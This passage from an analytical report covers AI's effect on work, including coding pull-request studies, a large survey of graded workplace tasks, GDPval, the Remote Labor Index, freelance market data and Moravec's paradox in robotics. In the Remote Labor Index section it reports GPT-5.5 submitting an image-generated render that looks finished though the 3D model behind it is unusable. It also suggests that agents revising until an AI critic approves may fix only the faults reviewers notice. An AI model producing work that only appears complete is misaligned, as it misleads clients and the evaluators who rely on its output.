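Hua counted pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and checked whether the project merged, or accepted, them within a week. Access to Fable 5 raised the share merged by 1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua also studied programmers who moved to a newer Claude model at one of five releases in 2026. For them, the share merged changed by −0.9 points, with an interval from −1.9 to +0.2.

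The merge rate had almost no room to improve. Before upgrading, programmers already got about 94.5% of their pull requests merged within a week, and 84% of programmers had every one merged. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests from the suspension study, Hua found that the programmer who opened the pull request had also merged it in 95% of cases, usually without anyone else's approval. Few of these pull requests got an outside review like the one in METR's study of AI-written code.

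The number of pull requests merged each week has no such ceiling. Programmers who upgraded merged 2.4% more than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. At Merali's rate of 8% less time per year of model progress, a model three to six months newer would raise output by about 2% to 4%. Hua's result is therefore compatible with both Merali's estimate and no gain at all. It makes a 20% or 30% increase in merged pull requests from a single upgrade unlikely. A stronger model might also let programmers attempt larger or harder changes, which a count of pull requests would not measure.

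## Six thousand workplace tasks rated by experienced workers

The experiments with translators, consultants and programmers covered only a few occupations. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, sampled written tasks from occupations across the US economy, from law to farming. Models did the tasks on their own instead of assisting workers, and people with experience in the occupation graded the answers.

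### From a list of jobs to 60,000 grades

The tasks come from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of what people in each occupation do. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify all 18,786 tasks and kept the 11,768 for which it estimated that a text-only language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. GPT-5 then wrote six short scenarios for each task and checked that a written answer could complete each scenario without further information. After dropping 232 tasks with too few valid scenarios, the researchers collected answers of up to 700 words from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

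The graders were US workers on Prolific with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each one chose a task, confirmed that the scenario was realistic, and graded answers from five models without being told that AI had written them. They also estimated how long the task would take a person. The researchers threw out about 43% of the data they first collected and gathered replacements. They excluded data if, for example, a grader had failed attention checks or given nearly everything the same grade. The July 2026 version of the paper covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 grades.

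The scale runs from 1 to 9. A 1 means someone would have to start from scratch, and a 7 means the answer is just good enough to use without edits. An 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 beats it. Across all models, including old and small ones, 60% of answers earned at least a 7, 49.7% earned at least an 8, and 27% earned a 9.

One five-minute task was to write three restaurant bills, two of which had to split a $6 happy-hour plate of calamari. The weaker of two answers charged the full $6 on each. Another task was to schedule a hotel's staff for a weekend using no more than 760 hours of labour. The weaker answer stated that its schedule met the limit but never added up the hours. The better answer listed every shift, and the shifts add up to the 514 hours it gives as the total.

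### How success falls with task length

Half of the scenarios would take a person 2.75 hours or more, by the graders' estimates, and a tenth would take at least 25 hours. Mertens and colleagues fitted

log-odds of a usable answer = 1.017 − 0.269 × log₁₀ T,

where T is the task's length in minutes. By this formula, models produce a usable answer to 69% of six-minute tasks, 63% of one-hour tasks, 57% of ten-hour tasks and 50% of hundred-hour tasks. The paper puts the loss at about 6.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in length. Part of that reflects differences between occupations, since the loss drops to about 4 points among tasks from the same occupation.

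Task length predicts average success rates much better than it predicts whether a single answer succeeds. When the researchers sorted the tasks into ten groups by length, the groups' average success rates lay close to a straight line (R² = 0.91). For single answers, the pseudo-R², a rough counterpart of R² for yes-or-no outcomes, was 0.005.

A time horizon means little when the success curve is this flat. For the best models of August 2025, the study's fitted trend implies an 80% horizon of under three minutes and a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, far longer than almost any task in the survey. METR's 50% horizon for GPT-5, released that month, was 3.6 hours. Horizons in the survey also doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's, although success on a 90-minute task rose only from about 60% to just over 70% in five quarters. On a nearly flat curve, a small rise in success greatly increases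 the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

### Sudden or gradual change

METR's data have a slope of −1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as the survey's. Mertens and colleagues call progress a "crashing wave" when the curve is steep and a "rising tide" when it is flat. With METR's slope, a model succeeds on 25% of tasks ten times as long as its horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. After the horizon grows a hundredfold, the model succeeds on 75% of those same tasks. With the survey's slope, the same growth raises its success rate from 43% to 57%. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026), an announcement by the researchers' own group, presents the result as evidence that crashing waves are the exception.

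How quickly the success rate on a task rises depends on both the slope and how fast horizons grow. The yearly gain in log-odds is the size of the slope multiplied by the number of tenfold increases in the horizon per year. In the survey, this is 0.41 a year for the best models, so a task would take about 6.7 years to go from 20% success to 80%. With METR's slope, it would take 4.6 years if horizons double every 196 days, as they have since 2019, and 2.1 years at the 89-day pace since 2024. Curves for single models can be steeper still. Mythos Preview's horizons of about 16 hours at 50% success and four hours at 80% imply a slope of about −2.3, which would shorten those periods to about two years and one year, respectively. Change is slower in the survey, but on METR's trend since 2019 the gap is smaller than the difference in slopes suggests.

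Mertens and colleagues explain the slope by treating a task as a chain of critical steps. A task of length T has N₀ × T^γ such steps, and a model completes B steps before its first fatal mistake. It succeeds if B is at least N₀ × T^γ. If log B follows a logistic distribution with spread σ, the slope of the curve is −γ / σ. A flat curve could therefore mean either that long tasks contain few extra critical steps or that the number of steps a model can complete varies widely between tasks, and the slope alone doesn't show which. The steep curve for METR's tasks is consistent with the idea that failing any one part means failing the whole task, but Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* notes that nobody knows whether this holds for other kinds of task.

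Some simpler explanations don't account well for the difference. Leaving out the shortest tasks in METR's set, some of which take seconds, changed its slope only from −1.08 to −0.99. The survey relies on workers' guesses about task length, whereas METR mostly timed people. Bad guesses do flatten a curve, but the typical guess would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to produce the whole difference. Graders who passed every attention check produced the same slope as those who failed one, so careless grading isn't an obvious cause either.

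Mertens and colleagues think the main reason for METR's steeper curve may be that its tasks, such as finding a subtle bug, have more clear-cut answers. The subject of programming doesn't seem enough to explain the difference, because the survey's slope for computer and mathematical occupations was −0.29, close to the average. The form of the work may matter more, since one fatal error can make code fail an automated test, while a manager may accept a report with a small flaw. Some software tests don't show the steep curve either. METR (2026) points out that on SWE-Lancer, a test built from freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and the models' success, though price should roughly track the hours of work.

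### Larger models and newer models

The survey also compares large models with small ones, and models from 2025 with those from 2023 and 2024. Mertens and colleagues counted a model as large if it had more than 100 billion parameters. Their regression estimates the effects of size and age together and lets both vary with task length. It gives these success rates for a small, older model, and the gains from changing one characteristic at a time:

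| Task length | Small, older model | Gain if large | Gain if newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 61% | 9 points | 6 points |
| 1 hour | 55% | 7 points | 7 points |
| 10 hours | 49% | 5 points | 8 points |
| 100 hours | 43% | 3 points | 9 points |

Larger models do better mainly on short tasks. Their advantage shrinks as tasks get longer, and this decline is four times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. Newer models do better by about the same amount at all task lengths, and the slight rise in the last column is well within the margin of error. Size and age matter equally on a one-hour task, but age matters about three times as much as size on a hundred-hour task.

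If model size is a proxy for training compute and model age is a proxy for better methods, compute mostly helps with short tasks, while better methods help with tasks of any length. Mertens and colleagues suggest that long tasks may require extra training, perhaps reinforcement learning, in how to combine shorter ones. That would fit the timing, since reasoning models became common in the newer group.

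But size is a poor stand-in for compute, because a developer can greatly increase training compute by using more text without making the model larger. The researchers also counted all the parameters in mixture-of-experts models, so GPT-OSS-120B counts as large although it uses only 5.1 billion parameters per token, while Llama 3.1 70B, which uses all of its 70 billion, counts as small. Several companies don't publish the size of their models.

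Model age reflects some growth in compute, both in training and per answer. The result is therefore good evidence that adding parameters helps less on long tasks, but weaker evidence that adding compute helps less on them. Testing the effect of compute would require models of the same age with known training compute, run at several levels of inference compute.

### Which kinds of work do best and worst

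Legal work had the lowest success rate, and installation, maintenance and repair had the highest:

| Kind of work | Usable answers | Average task length |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 16.3 hours |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours |
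| Healthcare support | 68.0% | 1.3 hours |
| Construction and extraction | 68.4% | 12.1 hours |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours |

Models do better at repair (69%) than at computing, but these figures count only the text-based tasks in each occupation, not physical repairs. Written work is a small part of a mechanic's job and may be easier than an engineer's, which is often the main product. GPT-5 also had instructions to write scenarios that matched the usual education and training for each occupation, so the difficulty of the tasks differed between occupations.

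Task length accounts for some of the differences. The average architecture and engineering task is about 16 times as long as the average healthcare support task. If the success rate falls by 4 to 6.6 points for each tenfold increase in length, that would account for roughly 5 to 8 points of the 13-point gap between them. Length can't explain the legal result, because legal tasks are shorter on average than engineering tasks and still have a lower success rate. The legal figure is based on only 600 grades, though, or about 120 scenarios.

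### What a written scenario leaves out

Turning a job into a short assignment can change the work involved. One O*NET task is to help students with coursework outside class. In the scenario, a tutor must outline how she would use a 30-minute video call with a student whose essay is due the next day. A good outline is useful, but tutoring also requires noticing when the student hasn't understood. In another scenario, rated as a week's work, a training specialist must design a nine-month leadership programme. A grader can check whether a 700-word answer mentions a budget and selection criteria, but can hardly tell whether the programme would produce better supervisors.

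The word limit could bias the slope in either direction. Mertens and colleagues point out that it should hurt long tasks most, which would make the curve steeper, but that 84% of answers stayed under 600 words, so the limit seldom mattered much. But a short answer to a long task contains fewer of the details where a week's work usually goes wrong. The curve may be flat partly because plans for long projects are about as easy to write as plans for short ones.

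The scenarios supply all the information needed and exclude work in which the model must open files, use software or ask a client follow-up questions. The initial screening removed the 37% of O*NET tasks that GPT-4 rated as having little potential for time savings. Both choices favour the models. GPT-5 wrote the scenarios and was also one of the models tested, which could have given it an advantage.

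A grade of 7 also doesn't mean a client would accept the work. The graders had no money or reputation at stake, and only one worker graded the five answers to each scenario. The survey didn't include answers written by people, so nobody knows how many of those would have earned a 7. In METR's study of AI-written code, maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that their projects had already merged. The 60% could therefore be closer to human performance than it looks, or it could be too generous because nobody had to use the work. MIT FutureTech itself contrasts AI's rapid progress with findings that it still fails on more than 95% of remote freelance projects.

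Mertens warns in Murray's *How will AI automation hit* against reading the success rates as the share of tasks that firms can or should automate today. A firm would first have to gather the information that the scenarios provide, and regulations may restrict how it can use that information. Cost matters too. Thompson, a co-author of the paper, argues in *We lead MIT's FutureTech program on the economics of AI* (2026) that firms will hand work to AI when it is cheaper than a person.

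### The projection to 2030

To estimate the pace of progress, Mertens and colleagues selected the best models of each quarter and added release date to the formula:

log-odds of a usable answer = 0.438 − 0.308 × log₁₀ T + 0.411 × R,

where R is the model's release date in years since January 2023. Each year multiplies the odds of success by e^0.411, or about 1.5. The table gives the results for a very short task, a task of median length and a very long one. The last two columns apply the formula to later dates.

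| Task length | April 2024 | August 2025 | January 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 67% | 78% | 96% |
| 2.75 hours | 57% | 70% | 93% |
| 120 hours | 44% | 58% | 89% |

This is close to the published projection that by 2030, models will complete most text-based tasks at minimally sufficient quality with 88% to 97% success. The projected range is 85% to 96% at average-worker quality and 78% to 91% at superior quality. The researchers also expect nearly perfect success at average-worker quality by 2035, but consider that much less certain.

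The trend comes from models released between 2023 and August 2025, with observed success rates mostly between 44% and 67%. The projection extends it by more than four years, into a range where the survey has little data. Mertens and colleagues got similar results with another common S-shaped formula, but other formulas could give much more different results. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four curves to METR's measurements and finds that they fit past data equally well but give very different forecasts. Mertens and colleagues also defined the best models broadly enough to include GPT-4o mini, though a stricter definition gave similar results.

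The trend in the odds will stay steady only if whatever produced it continues. Mertens and colleagues doubt that it will, because training compute has already grown by several orders of magnitude, further growth may become too expensive, and progress in algorithms may be slowing. They therefore treat their projection as an upper bound. Progress could exceed that bound if AI speeds up its own development, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest it may. Repeating the survey with newer models would help test the projection. By the formula, the best models released in October 2026 should produce usable answers to about 78% of median-length tasks.

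The survey suggests that AI's success is rising gradually across many kinds of written work at once. Axios' *MIT study challenges AI job apocalypse narrative* (2026) presented the first version of the paper as evidence that AI won't replace workers en masse, which is a broader claim than the survey supports. A gradual rise can still reach a high level, and Mertens and colleagues say their findings suggest that AI could substantially disrupt the labour market in the near future. They also note that moving to other written tasks that AI currently does less well may give workers little protection.

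Models would still fail often at the projected rates. At 93% success, a model fails on one median-length task in 15, and if failures were independent, it would complete ten in a row about half the time. Someone would have to find the bad answers, which may take nearly as much expertise as doing the work. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, particularly when mistakes are costly and hard to detect. By the formula, models would not reach 98% on median-length tasks until 2033.

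## Complete professional projects

The workers who graded the survey's answers read at most 700 words of text. Clients often pay for other kinds of work, such as a spreadsheet with working formulas, a film with a soundtrack or drawings that a builder can follow. Two tests, GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, compare AI models' finished work of this kind with what a professional produced from the same instructions. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched or beat the professional in about 85% of comparisons on GDPval, but on only 6% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

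### GDPval

OpenAI introduced GDPval in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses, accountants and software developers, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, 30 for each occupation. A model receives a written request and any reference files, and returns a document, spreadsheet, set of slides or similar product. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

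Other experts from the same occupation then compare the model's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which. The score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Two equally good professionals would each win about half the time, apart from ties, so a score near 50% means the model is roughly level with the expert.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 38.8%. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 84.9% for GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but these are its results for its own models on its own test. The score also doesn't distinguish a narrow loss from a disastrous one.

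### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, built the Remote Labor Index (RLI) from real freelance projects. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects came from 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The researchers collected 550 projects and kept 240. Each includes the client's brief, the input files, the professional's finished work, and a record of how long the work took and what it cost. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few much longer projects raise the average to 28.9 hours.

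The work includes architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. The researchers excluded physical labour, work that involves talking to the client (such as tutoring), and work whose results take a long time to judge (such as improving a website's search ranking).

Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass by a majority vote of three evaluators. Scale Labs reports that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but when only 3% of projects pass, two people passing projects at random at that rate would also agree about 94% of the time.

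| Date | Best result so far | Projects passed, out of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 6 | 2.5% |
| June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 99 | 41.3% |

The counts are calculated from the published percentages. Fable 5's first published score was 16.1%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that evaluators had results for only 218 projects when the US government restricted access to the model. Even if Fable 5 had failed all the remaining projects, it would have scored 14.6%, well ahead of every earlier model.

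The November figures come from *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. The next four models after Fable 5.2 were Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%), GPT-6 Astra (20.8%), Claude Fable 5.1 (17.9%) and Google's Argon, a Gemini model (17.1%). With 240 projects, chance alone could move a score near 20% by about five points either way, so it could also explain the order of these four. Fable 5.2's lead is far too large to be chance. Without that model, the best score would have risen by only 5.5 points since July.

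### A slow start and a sudden rise

In June 2026, the best score on the RLI was still below 5% after six months. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, a Scale AI researcher who worked on the index, said in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (Dunham, 2026) that agents could complete parts of a project but rarely the whole thing reliably. A month later, the best score had risen to almost 16%.

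A project with several requirements can produce this pattern without any jump in the underlying ability. Suppose a project has ten requirements, the agent meets each one independently with the same probability, and the project fails if it misses any. An agent that meets each requirement 69% of the time completes 2.4% of projects. At 83% it completes 16%, and at 91.5% it completes 41%. From the first case to the last, the failure rate on each requirement falls from 31% to 8.5%, while the share of completed projects rises about 17-fold. Real requirements vary in difficulty and aren't independent, but the example shows why a low automation rate can hide a lot of progress. The RLI also has an Elo rating, based on comparisons between two AI products, and Scale Labs found that newer models rated consistently higher even when nearly all of them failed.

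According to Welingelichte Kringen, the Center for AI Safety said the automation rate was doubling every three months. That matches the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year, but it can't continue for long, because two more doublings would pass 100%. The log-odds of the automation rate, which have no upper limit, rose by 3.3 over the same period, nearly eight times the yearly pace in the survey of written tasks.

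Some of that rise comes from changes in how the researchers ran the models. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, whose text costs more. Agents had up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when they needed one, and a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client might, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the money ran out. The researchers didn't run the older models under the same conditions, so the scores don't show how much of the rise comes from better models and how much from the new setup.

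### The bathroom that existed only as a picture

One RLI client wanted to redesign a bathroom. The client provided a scanned property plan, site photographs and measurements, and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts and photorealistic pictures, called renders, of the new room.

An architect would normally build a 3D model to the measured dimensions, assign materials to its surfaces, add lights and have the software render a picture from a chosen viewpoint. Every picture then shows the same room. If the client wants the shower moved, the architect changes the model and renders new pictures.

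GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive render, but it had made the picture with an image generator. The accompanying 3D model was a set of bare, misshapen shapes. The picture therefore didn't show whether the fittings would go into the real room, and a second view from the same generator might have shown a different room. Someone who looked only at the picture could easily have accepted the work.

Fable 5's floor plan was more accurate and its 3D model more detailed, but the Center for AI Safety still considered the result unacceptable as finished work. It also rejected Fable 5's engagement ring, which looked much better than earlier attempts but had crude, rounded prongs holding the stone. Sehwag gives the example of a beautiful window with the wrong dimensions, which no client would pay for.

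Scale Labs' analysis of the early agents' failures suggests that the bathroom's faults were typical. Of the failed projects, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had damaged or wrong files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house that changed shape between views. The figures add up to more than 100% because some projects failed in more than one way.

### When an AI grades the work

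Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both products and decides whether a client would accept the AI's version. The researchers adjusted its passing threshold until it matched the human pass rate of 3.3% for four earlier systems. They then gave it work by two models it hadn't seen before:

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
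| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge's score was almost three times the human evaluators' score for GPT-5.5 and more than twice their score for Opus 4.8. Both of the judge's scores were above the 15.8% that human evaluators gave Fable 5. Its ranking of the models was still close to the human ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order.

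The Center for AI Safety's explanation is that judging a project requires the same skills as doing it. A judge has to open the 3D file, operate the program and inspect the shapes to detect the false render, and agents are still weak at using such software. The critic may have added to the problem, because an agent that revises its work until an AI reviewer approves it may fix only the faults that such reviewers notice. A threshold set on earlier work would then be too lenient.

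AI grading seems to work better on GDPval, where OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts about five percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other, though OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them. A developer can reasonably use an AI judge to check whether a new version has improved, but a client deciding whether to use AI instead of a freelancer needs the absolute pass rate, which the RLI judge got badly wrong.

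### Why the same models score so differently

Three OpenAI models have scores on both tests, though not necessarily at the same settings:

| Model | GDPval: wins and ties | RLI: automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

RLI projects are longer, averaging 28.9 hours compared with about 7, but length explains little of the gap. On METR's tasks, where success falls steeply with length, a fourfold increase in length would cut a success rate of 85% to about 74%, still far above 6%. Within the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that success didn't fall as projects got longer and may have risen slightly. Models couldn't do some jobs that take a professional little time, such as transcribing music or testing a fast-moving game, but took minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would take a person hours. The Center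 therefore decided against calculating time horizons for the RLI.

Context probably matters more. GDPval uses requests written for a test, with the context the model needs included in the request and its attachments. In OpenAI's experiments, GPT-5 did worse when the request left out some of that context. RLI projects also come with all the necessary files, but the agent may have to study a dozen photographs and scans to work out what the client wants. Neither test lets the model ask the client questions.

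The products differ even more. Much of GDPval's work ends in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, which a model can write with a few lines of code and check by reading the text. RLI projects often require video, sound or 3D models in several files that have to match. The agent must operate programs designed for a person with a mouse and find mistakes by looking at the result. Early agents succeeded in only a few kinds of RLI project, including report writing and data retrieval, which are close to the office work in GDPval, and sound effects and logos, where a single generated file can be the whole product.

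In both GDPval and the RLI, evaluators judge whether the AI's work is at least as good as a professional's. But GDPval's experts don't know which version the professional made, and they can prefer the AI's. RLI evaluators use the professional's work, which a client had already accepted, as the reference, so they may be quicker to fail an AI product that is different but usable. Another competent freelancer would probably fail some of these comparisons too, which would put the human level on the RLI below 100%.

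The products and the software are probably the main causes, given where the early agents succeeded. Measuring how much the standard contributes would require the same evaluators to grade both sets of work under the same rules. Until someone does that, GPT-5.5's 85% is better treated as evidence about well-specified office documents, and its 6% as evidence about freelance projects with a large share of design and media work.

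### Release date, test scores and cost as substitutes for compute

Developers of the leading 2026 models don't publish their training compute, so outsiders can't calculate how much the automation rate rises when it increases tenfold. Release date, general test scores and running cost are available as rough substitutes for training compute.

Release date predicts the RLI ranking very well over long periods but much less well over short ones. Among 16 models and agents released between June 2025 and November 2026, excluding Manus because it runs on other companies' models, the rank correlation between release date and automation rate is about 0.97. Newer models also had more compute, better methods and, in many cases, a better test setup, so the correlation doesn't show which of these mattered. Among the five leaders in November, all released within about ten weeks, the correlation is only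 0.4. Google's Argon was among the newest of the five and had the lowest score.

General test scores only partly match RLI results. Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in November 2025, but it passed only 3 RLI projects, while Claude Opus 4.5, released the same month, passed 9. With so few passes, the difference could be due to chance. METR's time horizons rank GPT-5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 in the same order as the RLI, but from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 the estimated horizon more than doubled while the number of projects passed rose by one.

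Running cost is the closest of the three to a measure of inference compute. In July, Fable 5 had three times the budget of Opus 4.8 and about twice its automation rate. But Fable 5 costs more for the same amount of text, and its budget was set higher so that it could finish its projects. It may therefore have done no more computation than Opus 4.8, or less if it is a larger model that works in fewer steps.

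The best test would be to run one model on the same projects at several budgets. The Center for AI Safety reports that its critic helps turn extra spending into better work, and plans to study the effect of cost more carefully. In the RLI ranking, GPT-5.2 passed only one more project at medium reasoning effort than at the default setting, 6 compared with 5. OpenAI found that GPT-5 did better on GDPval when it reasoned for longer. This is evidence that inference compute helps with complete office tasks, but it doesn't show how much training compute contributes.

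### What clients are buying

Upwork, the source of the RLI's projects, has also studied changes in freelance demand. It published the results with OpenAI in November 2026 as OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which finds that clients are asking for different services and different mixes of skills, and that they budget more for projects involving AI. Both companies have an interest in that message, because OpenAI sells the technology and Upwork earns money when clients hire freelancers.

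MakhanaMornings' *Bigger AI freelance budgets do not necessarily mean better hourly pay* (2026) compares AI-related job posts with others in the same category and month. Fixed-price budgets were about 52% higher for AI-related work, but the hourly rates clients offered were only 1.5% higher. On hourly contracts, AI-related work took about 41% more hours in the first 90 days. Combined with the slightly higher rate, that makes 43% more money per contract, which is not far from the difference in fixed-price budgets. The two figures come from different contracts, but they suggest that AI-related projects pay more mostly because they involve more work. They don't show that AI caused clients to spend more, since companies with large projects may be more likely to ask for AI.

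IT Business Net's *The Future Of Work And The Laptop Lifestyle* (2026) reports that Upwork's chief executive told investors that AI had reduced activity on contracts of $500 or less. The median RLI project, at $200, falls in that range. Upwork cut about a quarter of its staff in May 2026. The total value of work on the platform fell by about 4% in the second quarter, though spending per active client reached a record.

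Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), a Chinese business article, cites counts by the data company Vollna in which Upwork job posts fell in 2025 by 32% for writing, 20% for translation and 27% for IT and networking. It also reports that contracts for generative AI and creative work grew by 90% in the year to early 2026, while average earnings per contract fell by 13%. This is consistent with the OpenAI and Upwork study, because AI-related projects can be larger than other projects in the same category and still pay less than they did a year earlier.

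In a working paper, Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of the University of California, Los Angeles tracked 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026. According to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026), demand fell by about 7% for the kinds of work most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, job history and client ratings became less useful for predicting who got hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

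Demand for freelance writing started falling long before AI agents could finish many projects. IT Business Net cites a study of nearly two million job posts that found a drop of roughly 30% within eight months of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. Almost three years after the launch, the best agent completed only 2.5% of RLI projects. Writing is easier for language models than most RLI work, but clients can also use a model to do part of a job themselves, or accept work worse than a professional's because it costs almost nothing. Neither counts as a success in the automation rate, though a freelancer may lose the job either way.

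## Physical work that stays hard although computation is cheap

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index leave out physical labour, although many people earn their living by cleaning, cooking, repairing, lifting or driving. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but could hardly match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. This observation became known as Moravec's paradox.

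Moravec thought that seeing and moving take an enormous amount of calculation that people don't notice, which implies that machines will master these skills once hardware is powerful enough. Some economists say the obstacle is that people can't state the rules they follow when they move, so programmers can't write them down. Many robot developers blame a lack of data, because no archive of touch and movement compares with the text on the internet. If either the economists or the developers are right, cheaper computation won't be enough by itself. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox predicts anything, and thinks it mostly describes which problems AI researchers choose to work on.

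### The calculation that nobody notices

Moravec based his estimates on the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and motion, and engineers had written programs that do the same. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) counts about a million image regions, each checked ten times a second, for a total of 10 million detections per second. A well-written program needs a few hundred instructions per detection, so matching the retina takes more than a billion instructions per second.

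Arithmetic is the opposite case. A computer adds two numbers with very few switching operations, while a person uses billions of nerve cells to process about one digit a second. *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991) estimated that an average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess or proving theorems, and a million times less capable at perception and movement. Moravec attributed the difference to evolution, since animals have competed at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old. A task can therefore feel effortless because a large and efficient part of the brain does it, and a machine needs a great deal of computation to match that.

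### What happened when the hardware arrived

Computers in robotics laboratories stayed at about one million instructions per second (1 MIPS) for decades. As computing became cheaper, the laboratories switched to cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The computers' speed began to rise around 1990 and reached 1,000 MIPS by 2000. Robots improved at about the same time. In 1980, Stanford University's Cart needed five hours to cross 30 metres of obstacles. By the early 1990s, several robots could map corridors as they moved, using about 10 MIPS.

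This is better evidence that compute matters than most historical trends are, because compute was flat for a long time and then rose. But methods improved too. In 1992 Moravec's laboratory found ways to make three-dimensional maps with about a hundredth of the calculation, a gain as large as the increase from 10 to 1,000 MIPS. The economist Robin Hanson argued more generally that if a lack of knowledge limits a field, there is no particular reason to expect its progress to follow computing power (Hanson and Moravec, 1998).

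Robots' ability to handle objects has improved much more slowly than their ability to move around. In 1991 Moravec expected the first "universal robots" between about 2000 and 2010. He thought they would do a billion calculations per second, and that some would clean bathrooms and cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. In 2000 he still thought that broadly competent robots with 5,000 MIPS might arrive by 2010. He correctly foresaw a mass market for small robot vacuum cleaners. But *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a review of what robots can do without human control, lists cooking simple meals as being at an "early research stage". Apart from specialised kitchen machines, no robot had made pasta or a salad.

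A single AI chip can now perform about 10^15 operations per second, roughly 200,000 times what Moravec expected a universal robot to need. Even if his estimate was far too low, a lack of speed can't easily explain why robots don't cook. But his estimates covered only the computation needed to use a skill. A machine that learns also needs computation to learn the skill, and robot developers might still have too little for that.

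### Rules that people follow but can't state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". A cyclist, for example, can balance without being able to explain how. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used this idea to predict which work computers would take over. They called a task routine if a programmer could write down explicit rules for it, as with bookkeeping or repetitive assembly, and non-routine if not. They expected computers to replace people in routine tasks and to help them with non-routine analysis and communication. They expected non-routine manual work, such as cleaning or driving a truck, to change little even as computing got cheaper, because programmers still couldn't write down the rules for it.

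Autor later named the problem Polanyi's paradox and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that it needs little flexibility, as they do in factories, or they can let the machine infer the rules from examples.

Physical Intelligence, a company that develops general-purpose models for robots, says that people can't program basic physical skills because they don't consciously understand them. Its *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) compares programming a robot to teaching someone the violin by giving instructions. The student still has to practise, and a robot is worse off because it lacks even basic skills such as holding a pencil.

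But language models show that unstated rules aren't a lasting barrier by themselves. Autor, Levy and Murnane classed legal writing as non-routine, but models in the survey of workplace tasks produced usable answers to about half of the legal tasks. The rules for writing a good legal letter are probably no easier to state than the rules for folding a shirt. Models do better at the letter because they can learn from the vast number of documents people have published, while hardly anyone records their finger movements.

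### Too few recordings of movement

*The Scale of Robot Training* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2026) roughly compares the amounts of data used to train robots and language models. One system from the robot maker Figure learned from 1,000 hours of data, and an open model from Nvidia learned from 40,000. A person would need about 100 million hours to read a language model's training text, 2,500 times the number of hours in the Nvidia data. The gap is very wide, although an hour of reading isn't equivalent to an hour of movement, and some companies may have larger private collections of robot data.

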